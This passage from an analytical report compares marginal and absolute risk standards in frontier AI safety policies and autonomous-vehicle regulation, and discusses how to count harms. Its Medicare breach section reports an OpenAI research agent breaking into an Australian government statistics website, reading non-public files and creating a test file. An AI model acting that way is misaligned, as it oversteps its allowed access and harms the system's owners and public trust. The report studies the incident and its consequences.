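|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.00 points |
| 2 | 1.99% | 0.99 points |
| 3 | 2.97% | 0.98 points |
| 13 | 12.25% | 0.89 points |

The 1% figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the true risk, but the pattern is the same for any small independent risk. The third developer adds almost as much risk as the first, so the presence of the other two doesn't excuse it. At 1% each, even the thirteenth developer adds nearly 0.9 percentage points.

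The third developer adds less if its catastrophes overlap with those that the others would cause. Let r be the proportion of its catastrophes that would have happened anyway because of the other two. Then

Added risk = 1% × (1 − r)

If the risks are independent, r is 1.99% and the third developer adds 0.98 percentage points. If half of the third developer's catastrophes would have happened anyway, it adds 0.5 points. It adds nothing only if r is 100%, in which case its risk is redundant.

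The value of r differs between kinds of risk. It may be high for a well-informed group that wants to make a weapon and could use any of the three models. It is probably low for loss of control, which could begin with a mistake in training one model at one company. A competitor's release might therefore justify weaker filters on biology questions but not weaker monitoring of a developer's own AI agents. OpenAI's clause allows for this by applying to one area of capability at a time.

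The added risk can also be more than 1 point. Suppose one model can design a dangerous virus but can't explain how to obtain the materials, while another can explain how to obtain them but can't design the virus. Either might be nearly harmless alone, but releasing the second after the first would give users both abilities. Williams and colleagues also raise the possibility that escaped models could exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour. The formula leaves out such interactions, which would make the total higher than the figure in the table.

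Complete overlap between models doesn't make a risk acceptable either. If all three developers' models enable the same attacks, the total risk is 1%, and each developer adds nothing to the risk the other two create. Yet the risk would disappear if all three stopped. A regulator that examined only marginal risk would have no reason to act against any of them.

### Anthropic's collective-action argument

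Anthropic's early policies set an absolute standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, defined the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept this approach. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon required the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic intended to bring the risk down to "acceptable levels". This threshold involved a comparison, because helping someone means letting them do more than they otherwise could, but the risk that remained after the safeguards had to be acceptable in itself.

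In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0. It separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no single developer can produce the result that everyone needs. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

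1. What matters to society is the total risk from all developers.
2. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.
3. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe.
4. So a careful developer shouldn't promise to pause regardless of what others do.

The argument depends on the second step. If there are three developers at 1% each and one pauses, the total risk falls from 2.97% to 1.99%, as long as the other two behave as before. The pause would do no good only if it raised the risk from each of the other two to about 1.5%, which is a large effect for one company's absence.

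A much smaller rise in competitors' risk cancels the benefit of a pause if the developer that pauses is safer than the others. Suppose its own risk is 0.2% and each of its two competitors has a risk of 1%. The total is 2.19% if it continues and 1.99% if it pauses, so a rise to 1.1% in each competitor's risk would cancel the benefit. Such a rise is plausible if the careful developer's research makes the whole industry safer, or if its customers would move to more dangerous products. The collective-action argument is therefore strongest for a developer with much better safeguards than its competitors, and a developer that weakens its safeguards to match theirs loses its best reason for continuing.

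Anthropic grants that the situation it describes has not yet arisen, but says it wants to prepare for it. It also describes its old policy as aiming at acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did. That is not quite accurate, since version 2.2 already made an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. Dependence on competitors is now part of the policy's basic structure. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its writer's own views rather than the company's, similarly notes that Anthropic warned in the older policies that it might drop key commitments if others didn't keep similar ones.

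The company also had reasons that don't concern marginal risk. Anthropic (2026) found its capability thresholds more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't argue that the risk was low, but these results didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Anthropic also cites a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that one company may be unable to achieve alone. For example, the highest security standard in a report by the RAND research institute is "currently not possible" to meet and would probably require help from national security agencies.

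Being unable to secure a dangerous model doesn't by itself justify building it, because a company can still decline to build it. The original promise to pause was meant for that situation. To justify going ahead, Anthropic must also argue that its pause would not make the world safer, so its case still depends mostly on the collective-action argument.

### Keeping total risk in view

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic still has to report absolute risk. Its regular risk reports must analyse, for each kind of threat, the risk that remains after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, suggests that a reader might expect such a report to excuse the risk by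 pointing to other developers.

If Anthropic judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that comparison affected its decision. It must also report the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must approve them too. These requirements were already in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

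These rules make it harder to quietly excuse a risk as marginal, but the company still judges its own case. Relying on marginal risk doesn't automatically trigger an outside review. Anthropic requires one only if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it, or if a report covers models that meet the capability threshold for automating AI research and its public version omits important information. A stricter policy would require outside review whenever the company justified a high absolute risk by comparing itself with competitors, since that is when it has the strongest motive to misjudge them.

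Version 3.4 also uses comparisons with competitors to raise standards. If Anthropic has a model capable of automating AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models have strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed those safeguards, and delay until it can. If even one of these competitors lacks strong safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

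### Whether marginal risk excuses recklessness

Critics of these clauses can point to other industries. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. European railways do compare new systems with existing ones, but they use the comparison to stop new systems from being more dangerous. The nearest precedent for the AI clauses may be research on viruses, where one more laboratory working with a familiar virus adds less risk than the first did, but such laboratories operate under strict outside supervision.

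The critics also expect a race to the bottom. If every developer may relax its safeguards when one competitor does, the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. This is true even if that company has few customers, because the clauses depend on its model's capabilities, not its number of users. The company that relaxed its safeguards first and those that followed would probably all deny responsibility.

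Courts may not accept that denial. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would cause his cancer. Any one mine could have protected him without changing the outcome, because exposure at the other four would still have caused the cancer. Some legal systems would still hold all five liable. A developer that recognised a danger and then removed its safeguards would also struggle to claim that nobody had foreseen the harm.

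Defenders of the marginal-risk standard can accept most of this and still deny that a company should always act as if its competitors did not exist. Safeguards take money and time. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. If a safeguard prevents nothing because attackers can easily use another model, the money could do more good elsewhere. And if a careful developer shuts down while the others continue, its customers and researchers may go to companies that care less about safety. People who insist on unilateral restraint need to show that it lowers the total risk, not just that the risk is too high.

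This reply is a somewhat persuasive objection to a promise to pause forever, but a much weaker one to strong safeguards or a short pause. In the three-developer example, a pause lowers the total risk unless the other developers become more dangerous, and there is little evidence about how they would react. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, at what the company called a real competitive cost. This suggests that a leading developer can pause temporarily without an agreement with its competitors, though nobody has shown how the pause affected the total risk.

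Both sides have reason to want standards that apply to everyone. OpenAI argues that shared standards would protect cautious laboratories from losing out to careless ones. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough. An outside body could also limit the total risk, which no developer can do alone. If the limit were 2%, three developers with equal and independent risks would each have to stay below about 0.67%, and six would each have to stay below about 0.34%. Each new developer would add to the total, so the outside body would have to decide whether to lower the existing developers' limits.

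## Automated driving: safer than a human, or safe enough

Regulators of driverless cars already apply the same rules to every company, and those rules draw on both baseline-relative and absolute standards. The human baseline is unusually easy to measure in this field because police and insurers have counted drivers' crashes for decades. Railway engineers developed versions of both standards before driverless cars existed.

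### Two railway rules

EN 50126, the European standard for railway safety, describes a French rule called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). Under GAMAB, a new system must carry no more risk in total than the comparable system already in use. It can be more dangerous in one respect, for example at level crossings, if it is safer by at least as much elsewhere. The baseline moves with each new system, but the rule never allows total risk to rise, so small increases can't add up over time.

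The same standard describes a German rule called MEM, for "minimum endogenous mortality", which is absolute. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, which the standard puts at 2 in 10,000 a year, for children aged 5 to 15. A new system may add at most a twentieth of that to a person's risk of dying:

0.05 × 0.0002 = 0.00001 per person per year

The MEM ceiling is one death a year for every 100,000 people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 36,560 road deaths in the United States in 2018, or about 11 per 100,000 people. If driverless cars replaced every human driver and killed just as many people, they would satisfy GAMAB, but their death rate would be about 11 times the MEM ceiling. To meet the ceiling, they would have to prevent about 91% of the deaths.

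The MEM result also depends on what counts as one system. If ten companies each ran a tenth of the cars, and each fleet counted separately, each fleet would add about 1.1 deaths per 100,000 people. Each would almost meet the ceiling, even though the total number of deaths would be the same.

### Careful and competent drivers in Britain

Section 2 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that British roads are safer with them than without them.

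The comparison with careful drivers uses a normative baseline, since it describes how people ought to drive. The comparison with how safe the roads would be without the vehicle uses a counterfactual baseline. A vehicle can meet either standard without meeting the other. If average drivers cause 2 injuries per million miles and careful drivers cause 1, a driverless car that causes 1.5 is less safe than a careful driver but makes the roads safer if it replaces average drivers.

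Now suppose the car causes only 0.9 injuries per million miles. If driverless cars take over 50 million of a city's 100 million miles, and cheap rides lead people to travel an extra 150 million miles in them, injuries rise from 200 to 280, even though the cars are safer per mile than a careful human driver.

The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), which were open for public comment until 9 September, set the safety standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act permits. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that a higher one would go beyond the emerging international rules and delay the safety benefits. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier proposed three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes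 an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. The people they consulted all wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but agreed on little else.

The department also decided against a numerical target because trials in Britain are too small to produce enough data, some police records are unreliable, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is on the road. It proposes ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be as safe as careful drivers. That is plausible for the mistakes people make, but a car could pass every test of its behaviour and still have a defect no driver has, like the car that couldn't detect red lights in low sun. The Act's yearly review of the whole fleet would have to catch such defects. The UK government's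 *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gives the second half of 2027 as the target for the detailed legislation.

### The European Union's hidden comparison

European law requires fully automated vehicles to be free of unreasonable safety risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an unreasonable risk as one that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in similar services and situations. The requirement is therefore close to GAMAB in substance, although it sounds like an absolute standard. The definition does not specify how good the human driver is. Manufacturers set their own acceptance criteria, and must take into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art.

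A footnote gives an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour), which the Commission derived from accident data for European buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable.

Counting deaths per hour favours slow vehicles. In ten million hours, a shuttle averaging 10 miles an hour covers 100 million miles, while a car averaging 50 covers 500 million. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*, American drivers have had between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. A shuttle that just met the European figure would therefore be barely safer per mile than the average American driver, while a car that just met it would be about six times as safe.

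The regulation also contains collision tests that don't depend on any baseline. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who steps out in plain view at walking pace. If another vehicle cuts in, the automated vehicle must avoid a crash whenever the time left before impact is at least

v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2

Here v is the closing speed, β is the braking deceleration (6 m/s² for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds the system needs to start braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds it needs to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

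Elsewhere, the regulation assumes that human drivers take 1.5 seconds to react. A driver with that reaction time would need about 3 seconds to avoid the same crash. A fixed test can therefore be too hard for a careful human to pass, which makes sense when the machine has an obvious advantage.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) keeps the definition of unreasonable risk but adds a stricter rule for cars that park themselves. They must "avoid all collisions" with anything in or entering their path. Their top speed is 30 km/h, so they can usually stop in time.

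### The United Nations rules

*UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules comprise a global technical regulation and UN Regulation No. 185, each made under a different treaty. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of its treaty on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of them object.

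Regulation 185 requires the system to be no less safe than "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted by the Department for Transport. Manufacturers must also show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. The companion text is stricter in one way, requiring that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", as quoted in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft.

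Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, a manufacturer presents a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that any remaining risk is reasonable. If countries define unreasonable risk as the EU does, the two tests in Regulation 185 will largely be the same.

It is also unclear what counts as a competent and careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records a British proposal that each manufacturer should explain how it applies the idea, with either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours. This would at least expose a manufacturer that had picked an easy baseline. The guidance was still in draft in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

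### Waymo's crashes and human crashes

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities. In a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the company's crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The paper covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove up to January 2025 with nobody behind the wheel.

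The study divided crashes into eleven types, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo had 96% fewer injury-reported crashes of this type (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). The Department for Transport lists 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer involving cyclists and motorcyclists. There were 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure is based on far fewer events. No crash type showed a statistically significant increase.

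The study covers too few miles to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over the same distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that rate. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute measure for now, although a car could prevent many injuries and still occasionally make a fatal mistake.

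### How the benchmark changes the result

An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues (2024) covered 7.1 million miles. Waymo had 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, against 4.68 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 55%. The reduction for crashes with a reported injury was 80%. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for the whole United States, so a comparison with the national figure would show almost no reduction.

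The national figure isn't directly comparable with the study's. It counts a collision between two cars once, while the study counted each vehicle in a crash. It also includes motorways and empty country roads, which have fewer crashes per mile than the city streets where Waymo was driving. Kusano and colleagues matched the type of road and vehicle.

They also corrected for unreported crashes. Drivers often settle minor crashes without calling the police, while American regulators require companies to report crashes of their driverless cars. Suppose police records show 2 human crashes per million miles but the true figure is 3. A driverless car with 1.5 crashes per million miles has a rate 25% below the recorded human rate and 50% below the true one. The correction helps Waymo and is an estimate, so a cautious reader would want to see the result with and without it.

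Recent cars with modern safety aids have fewer insurance claims than average, but Waymo's cars have far fewer still. Insurers' data for 25.3 million Waymo miles show 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, the reductions are 86% and 90%. These figures imply that the recent cars had about 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than average.

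Sobriety and attention could matter much more. The average crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, whereas the draft British principles call for comparisons with unimpaired, undistracted drivers who obey the rules. There is no agreed crash rate for such drivers, but it is easy to calculate how the results of the 7.1-million-mile study would change under different assumed rates.

| Careful drivers' crash rate, as a share of the average | Waymo's injury crashes, by comparison | Waymo's police-reported crashes, by comparison |
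|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% fewer | 55% fewer |
| 60% | 67% fewer | 25% fewer |
| 40% | 50% fewer | 13% more |
| 20% | Equal | 125% more |

The injury result is robust, because careful drivers would need an injury rate below a fifth of the average to beat Waymo. The result for police-reported crashes is less secure. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, made a more direct comparison by simulating a small set of real fatal crashes. A model of a driver who was always sober and attentive avoided 62.5% of them, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The software still did better, but it was left with two-thirds as many crashes as the ideal driver, a smaller advantage than in the injury result, where its rate was about a fifth of the average driver's.

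### Who gets hurt when the average falls

A lower average can conceal a transfer of risk. Suppose 100 people a year are seriously injured in a city, 60 in cars and 40 on foot. After driverless cars arrive, the figures are 20 and 48. Total injuries have fallen by 32%, but injuries to pedestrians, who may never have chosen to use the cars, have risen by 20%. Such a car would do badly under the draft British principles, which include avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk" to any group. The EU regulation forbids giving the lives of people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside. Waymo's figures show no sign of this problem, since its pedestrian crashes fell by more than its average.

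Even if every group gains, some of the people injured would have been safe with a human driver, and the totals don't identify them, just as they don't identify the users newly injured by the health assistant's update. Critics can add that any competent driver would have avoided some of these crashes, possibly including the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. In court, thirty years without an accident doesn't excuse a driver who runs someone over, and it is hard to see why a company's good average should excuse its software.

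The usual reply is that people die while everyone waits for better software. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND research institute compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them early saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios. As a rough calculation, if driverless cars covered a tenth of American miles with 20% fewer deaths per mile, they would save about 730 lives a year at the 2018 death rate. Waiting five years for near-perfect cars would therefore mean about 3,700 more deaths.

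This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but a much weaker one against requiring a company to fix a known defect, because a regulator can often let the cars keep running while barring them from the conditions that trigger the defect. The argument also assumes that people will use the cars. If a few shocking crashes turned the public against them, deploying them early could delay the benefits.

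### How much safer people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people how much traffic risk they would accept from human drivers and from driverless cars. Respondents would tolerate driverless cars as readily as human drivers only if the cars were four to five times as safe, which means 75% to 80% fewer deaths. Half of them hoped for about a hundredth of today's risk. If Waymo's cars reduced deaths by the same proportion as its figures show for injuries, they would meet the first standard, but no published evidence shows a reduction close to the second.

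In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly extreme demands and attributed them partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. People who believe this have little reason to be impressed by a car that is safer than the average driver. Many of them are wrong about their driving, but their belief is still a sensible reason to ask for a better benchmark.

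British evidence points the same way but gives no multiple. The Department for Transport reports that 56% of respondents to an earlier government consultation supported the competent and careful standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one, though people who answer consultations are not a representative sample. Participants in six workshops commissioned by the department moderately supported the standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. The department also cites a survey by DG Cities, a research company, which found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support. That finding weakens the department's case for the lower standard, because a car that more people trust may save more lives even if it arrives later.

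These surveys measure what people say they would accept, and most respondents had probably never ridden in a driverless car. The results are useful to a company that wants customers, but they don't determine what a regulator should allow. A pedestrian bears the risk of other people's choices and may reasonably want more safety than a passenger in a hurry does.

### Requiring both tests

A regulator can require a vehicle to pass a comparison and a ceiling together. If R is the vehicle's injury rate, H the rate for careful drivers in the same conditions and T a fixed ceiling, then the vehicle may operate only if

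R ≤ H and R ≤ T

Like Unruh's account of harm, this rule combines a baseline with a threshold. Suppose the ceiling is 20 serious injuries per 100 million miles.

| Where the car drives | Careful drivers | Driverless car | Comparison | Ceiling of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City with dangerous junctions | 40 | 30 | Passes | Fails |
| Quiet suburb | 10 | 15 | Fails | Passes |
| Motorway | 15 | 8 | Passes | Passes |

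The suburban car fails the comparison because it would make a safe place more dangerous, although its injury rate looks low. The city car passes the comparison only because the streets there are so dangerous, and it exceeds the ceiling. But banning it would do harm, because careful drivers would injure 10 more people over the same distance, and average drivers even more. In such a place, a ceiling therefore works better as a reason to impose lower speeds, a smaller fleet or a deadline for improvement than as a reason to refuse permission.

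Neither test would detect cars that shifted risk to pedestrians or failed to recognise red lights in low sun, if the total stayed low enough. A regulator also needs limits for each group of road users and fixed tests of particular situations, like the EU's rule on vehicles that cut in. Regulation 185 requires both a comparison and freedom from unreasonable risk, but it gives no figure for unreasonable risk, so the authority approving the city's cars would have to decide whether 30 was too many.

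## How one failure causes several harms

A crash rate counts each collision once, but one collision can harm several people, each in several ways. A scorer who records only "one incident" misses most of this harm, but one who lists every bad effect may record the same loss several times under different names.

The chatbot told the man with chest pain to rest, and this advice harmed at least two people, because his daughter now has to look after him. It also set back several of the man's interests. His heart is weak, he has lost three months' pay, and his employer no longer trusts him with hard jobs. Some effects led to others. For example, he missed the rent because he had lost his pay, and his landlord evicted him.

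People can also respond to a failure by doing something wrong themselves. Suppose the company discovers the dangerous answer in March but doesn't warn its other users until June. The right baseline for this delay is a prompt warning, not a chatbot that never made the mistake, because the company could have made the same mistake and warned everyone the next day. By that baseline, the delay didn't harm the man, who had already had his heart attack, but it harmed anyone who followed the same advice in April.

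The delay itself fails Hoffmann and Frase's test for an AI harm because it isn't directly linked to the system. Without the bad answer there would have been nothing to disclose, but the company's staff chose to wait, and a better chatbot would not change that habit.

### When two harms are distinct

Harms to different people are distinct even when one leads to the other, so the daughter's lost evenings are a separate harm from her father's weak heart. For a single person, a workable test is to imagine repairing one effect after the fact and check whether the other remains. If someone repays the father's lost wages, his heart is still weak, so he suffered two harms. But "he lost three months' pay" and "his savings are three months' pay lower" describe one harm, because repairing either repairs both.

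The imagined repair has to come after all the effects have happened. If we instead imagined preventing the first effect, the whole chain would look like one harm, because the man would have kept his flat if he had received his wages on time. Paying him now doesn't return the flat, so the eviction is a further harm. His rent debt is not a further harm, because the repaid wages would cover it.

The test also gives a sensible answer to the case that Rabenberg used against Hanser's theory, in which someone stops a bodyguard from preventing a broken arm. Once the arm has healed, the lost protection matters only if another attack is likely, so the case normally counts as one harm. The test works less well for effects that nobody can repair. Scorers then have to judge whether a cure for the man's heart would also end his tiredness, and they may disagree.

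### One loss and many harmful events

Critics of the counterfactual account can object that it implies many harms where there is only one. Suppose the man's welfare is 50 and would have been 90 with prompt treatment. The chatbot advised him to rest, he went to bed, his artery stayed blocked overnight, and part of his heart muscle died. If any one of these four events had not happened, his welfare would have been 90. On the counterfactual account, each event therefore harmed him by 40. A scorer who added up these harms would get 160, although the man had one heart attack and lost only 40.

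A defender can reply that the account determines which events are harmful, not how many separate losses a person has suffered. Four events can share one shortfall, so it is a mistake to add up their figures as if each event had a separate shortfall.

Klocksiem's defence, which lets context settle what "would have" means, suggests a further reply. A cardiologist reviewing the case wants to know what the blockage did, while a court wants to know what the advice did. Each inquiry usually concerns one event, so there is one harm to report. Carlson's doubt about context also applies here, since the man's loss doesn't depend on who is asking about it. But the reply only requires the choice of event to vary between inquiries, and the loss of 40 can stay the same in all of them.

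### Better off overall, worse off in one respect

One failure can also accompany a benefit. Suppose the health assistant sends a woman with a blood clot to hospital in time, which is worth 60 units of welfare to her. It also passes her conversation to her employer, who withdraws a promotion worth 10, and she values the lost privacy at 5. Compared with never having used the assistant, she is better off by

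60 − 10 − 5 = 45

The assistant therefore benefited her overall but harmed her finances and privacy. The company might be tempted to report only the 45.

That would be wrong, because the assistant could have saved her life without telling her employer. If the scorer evaluates the disclosure separately, the scorer compares it with a world where she got the same advice and kept her privacy, and the disclosure harmed her overall by 15. A rescuer who has to break someone's leg to save her is different, because the rescuer could not have saved her without breaking it, though the leg still needs treatment.

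### A loss that somebody else makes good

A third party can also hide a harm by repairing it. In Richens and colleagues' case of the sympathetic colleague, suppose Bob starts with $100, Alice steals all of it, and the colleague gives him $100. Then

Bob's money = 100 − theft + gift

The theft affects Bob by two routes. It takes his money directly, and it prompts the colleague to give him more. A path-specific measure of harm counts only the effect along chosen routes, so here the scorer holds the size of the gift constant and changes only the theft.

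| How the scorer treats the gift | Bob's money with the theft | Bob's money without it | Harm of the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets it follow the theft | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Fixes it at $0 | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Fixes it at $100 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

The first row compares Bob's final position with and without the theft and shows no harm. The other two rows exclude the theft's effect through the colleague by holding the gift constant, and here the amount the scorer chooses for the gift doesn't change the result. The theft cost Bob $100, and the colleague's gift made up for it.

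The path-specific figure is the right one for judging what Alice did, but it is poorly suited to deciding who needs compensation, because Bob has his money back and the colleague is $100 poorer. Attributing $100 of harm to Alice for each of them would give a total of $200, though together they have lost only $100.

We need a reason from outside the equations to leave out the gift. Here we have a good one, because the colleague gave the money freely and Alice deserves no credit for it. Deciding what to count is harder if Alice herself puts the money back an hour later, before Bob notices. It seems more natural to say that she infringed his right to his property without making him worse off than to say that she harmed him by $100 and then benefited him by $100.

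### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that its model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. The company had found no evidence that the model reached patients' records, personal information or login details, or that it deleted anything.

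According to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records. Officials said the agent had accessed only public information on three other government sites. It also tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, which was a near miss.

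These reassurances come from the company whose agent broke in and from a government whose systems failed to detect the break-in, so neither source is neutral. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the incident but not the findings. The last column of the table assumes that nobody misused any data.

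| Possible harm | Who bears it | Evidence | If nobody misused any data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised reading of non-public files | Services Australia | Established | Rests on a right to keep the files closed |
| Staff time spent on the response | Services Australia and taxpayers | Established, size unknown | Survives a baseline-relative test, at least in part |
| Late notice | Services Australia | Delay established, wrong alleged, resulting loss only possible | Rests on a right to be told |
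| Exposure of medical records | Patients | Only possible, with no evidence so far | No harm if nobody read any records |
| Worry and loss of trust | The public | Only possible | Survives for anyone who was distressed |

The clearest shortfall is staff time, because analysts at Services Australia worked overnight on 14 September to investigate the breach when they could have done something else. The agency would have needed to repair the flaw in its website anyway, since the flaw existed before the agent found it. Learning about it may have left the agency better off overall, if a criminal would otherwise have found it first. OpenAI can't take much credit for that, because a tester with the agency's permission could have provided the same benefit.

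Whether reading the files was a harm under a baseline-relative test depends on what counts as an interest. If control over one's files is an interest in itself, the agency lost something it would otherwise have kept. If the agency cares about control only because of what outsiders might do with the files, a reading that led to nothing left it no worse off, though it still infringed a right. The second view seems right for program settings but much less convincing for medical records, because a patient may reasonably mind a stranger knowing her diagnosis even if he never tells anyone.

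OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after it knew about the breach, though Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August but didn't email the agency until 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that no notice came before 10 September.

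If nobody else used the flaw in those weeks, the delay made no one worse off, and the complaint depends on whether OpenAI owed the government a prompt warning. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that notice was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. That is how the companies see their legal position, but a moral duty can exist without a statute. For example, a plumber who realises he left a customer's back door unlocked ought to tell her that day.

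Whether the break-in was illegal is less clear than some reports suggest. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but in the statement it describes, police said only that no investigation had begun because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article adds that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the notice arrived. The meeting was a missed opportunity to tell the government, but it is not evidence that anyone deliberately concealed the breach.

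Public worry is hard to score on the counterfactual account. Nobody could have worried about the breach if OpenAI had stayed silent, so its honest notice counts as one cause of the distress. But the notice also let the agency close the flaw, so it probably did more good than harm. Scoring only the distress would give companies a reason to say nothing.

The repair test separates these harms quite well. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology to a parliamentary inquiry and supported mandatory reporting of such incidents. An apology is a fitting response to an infringed right, and payment can cover the analysts' night shift, but neither remedy replaces the other.

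### Harms in 499 incidents

It takes many cases to show how often harms occur together. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 publicly reported incidents in which systems that generate text, images, audio or video were at fault. They took the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. Two researchers practised classifying a random tenth of the incidents, then classified the rest independently and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

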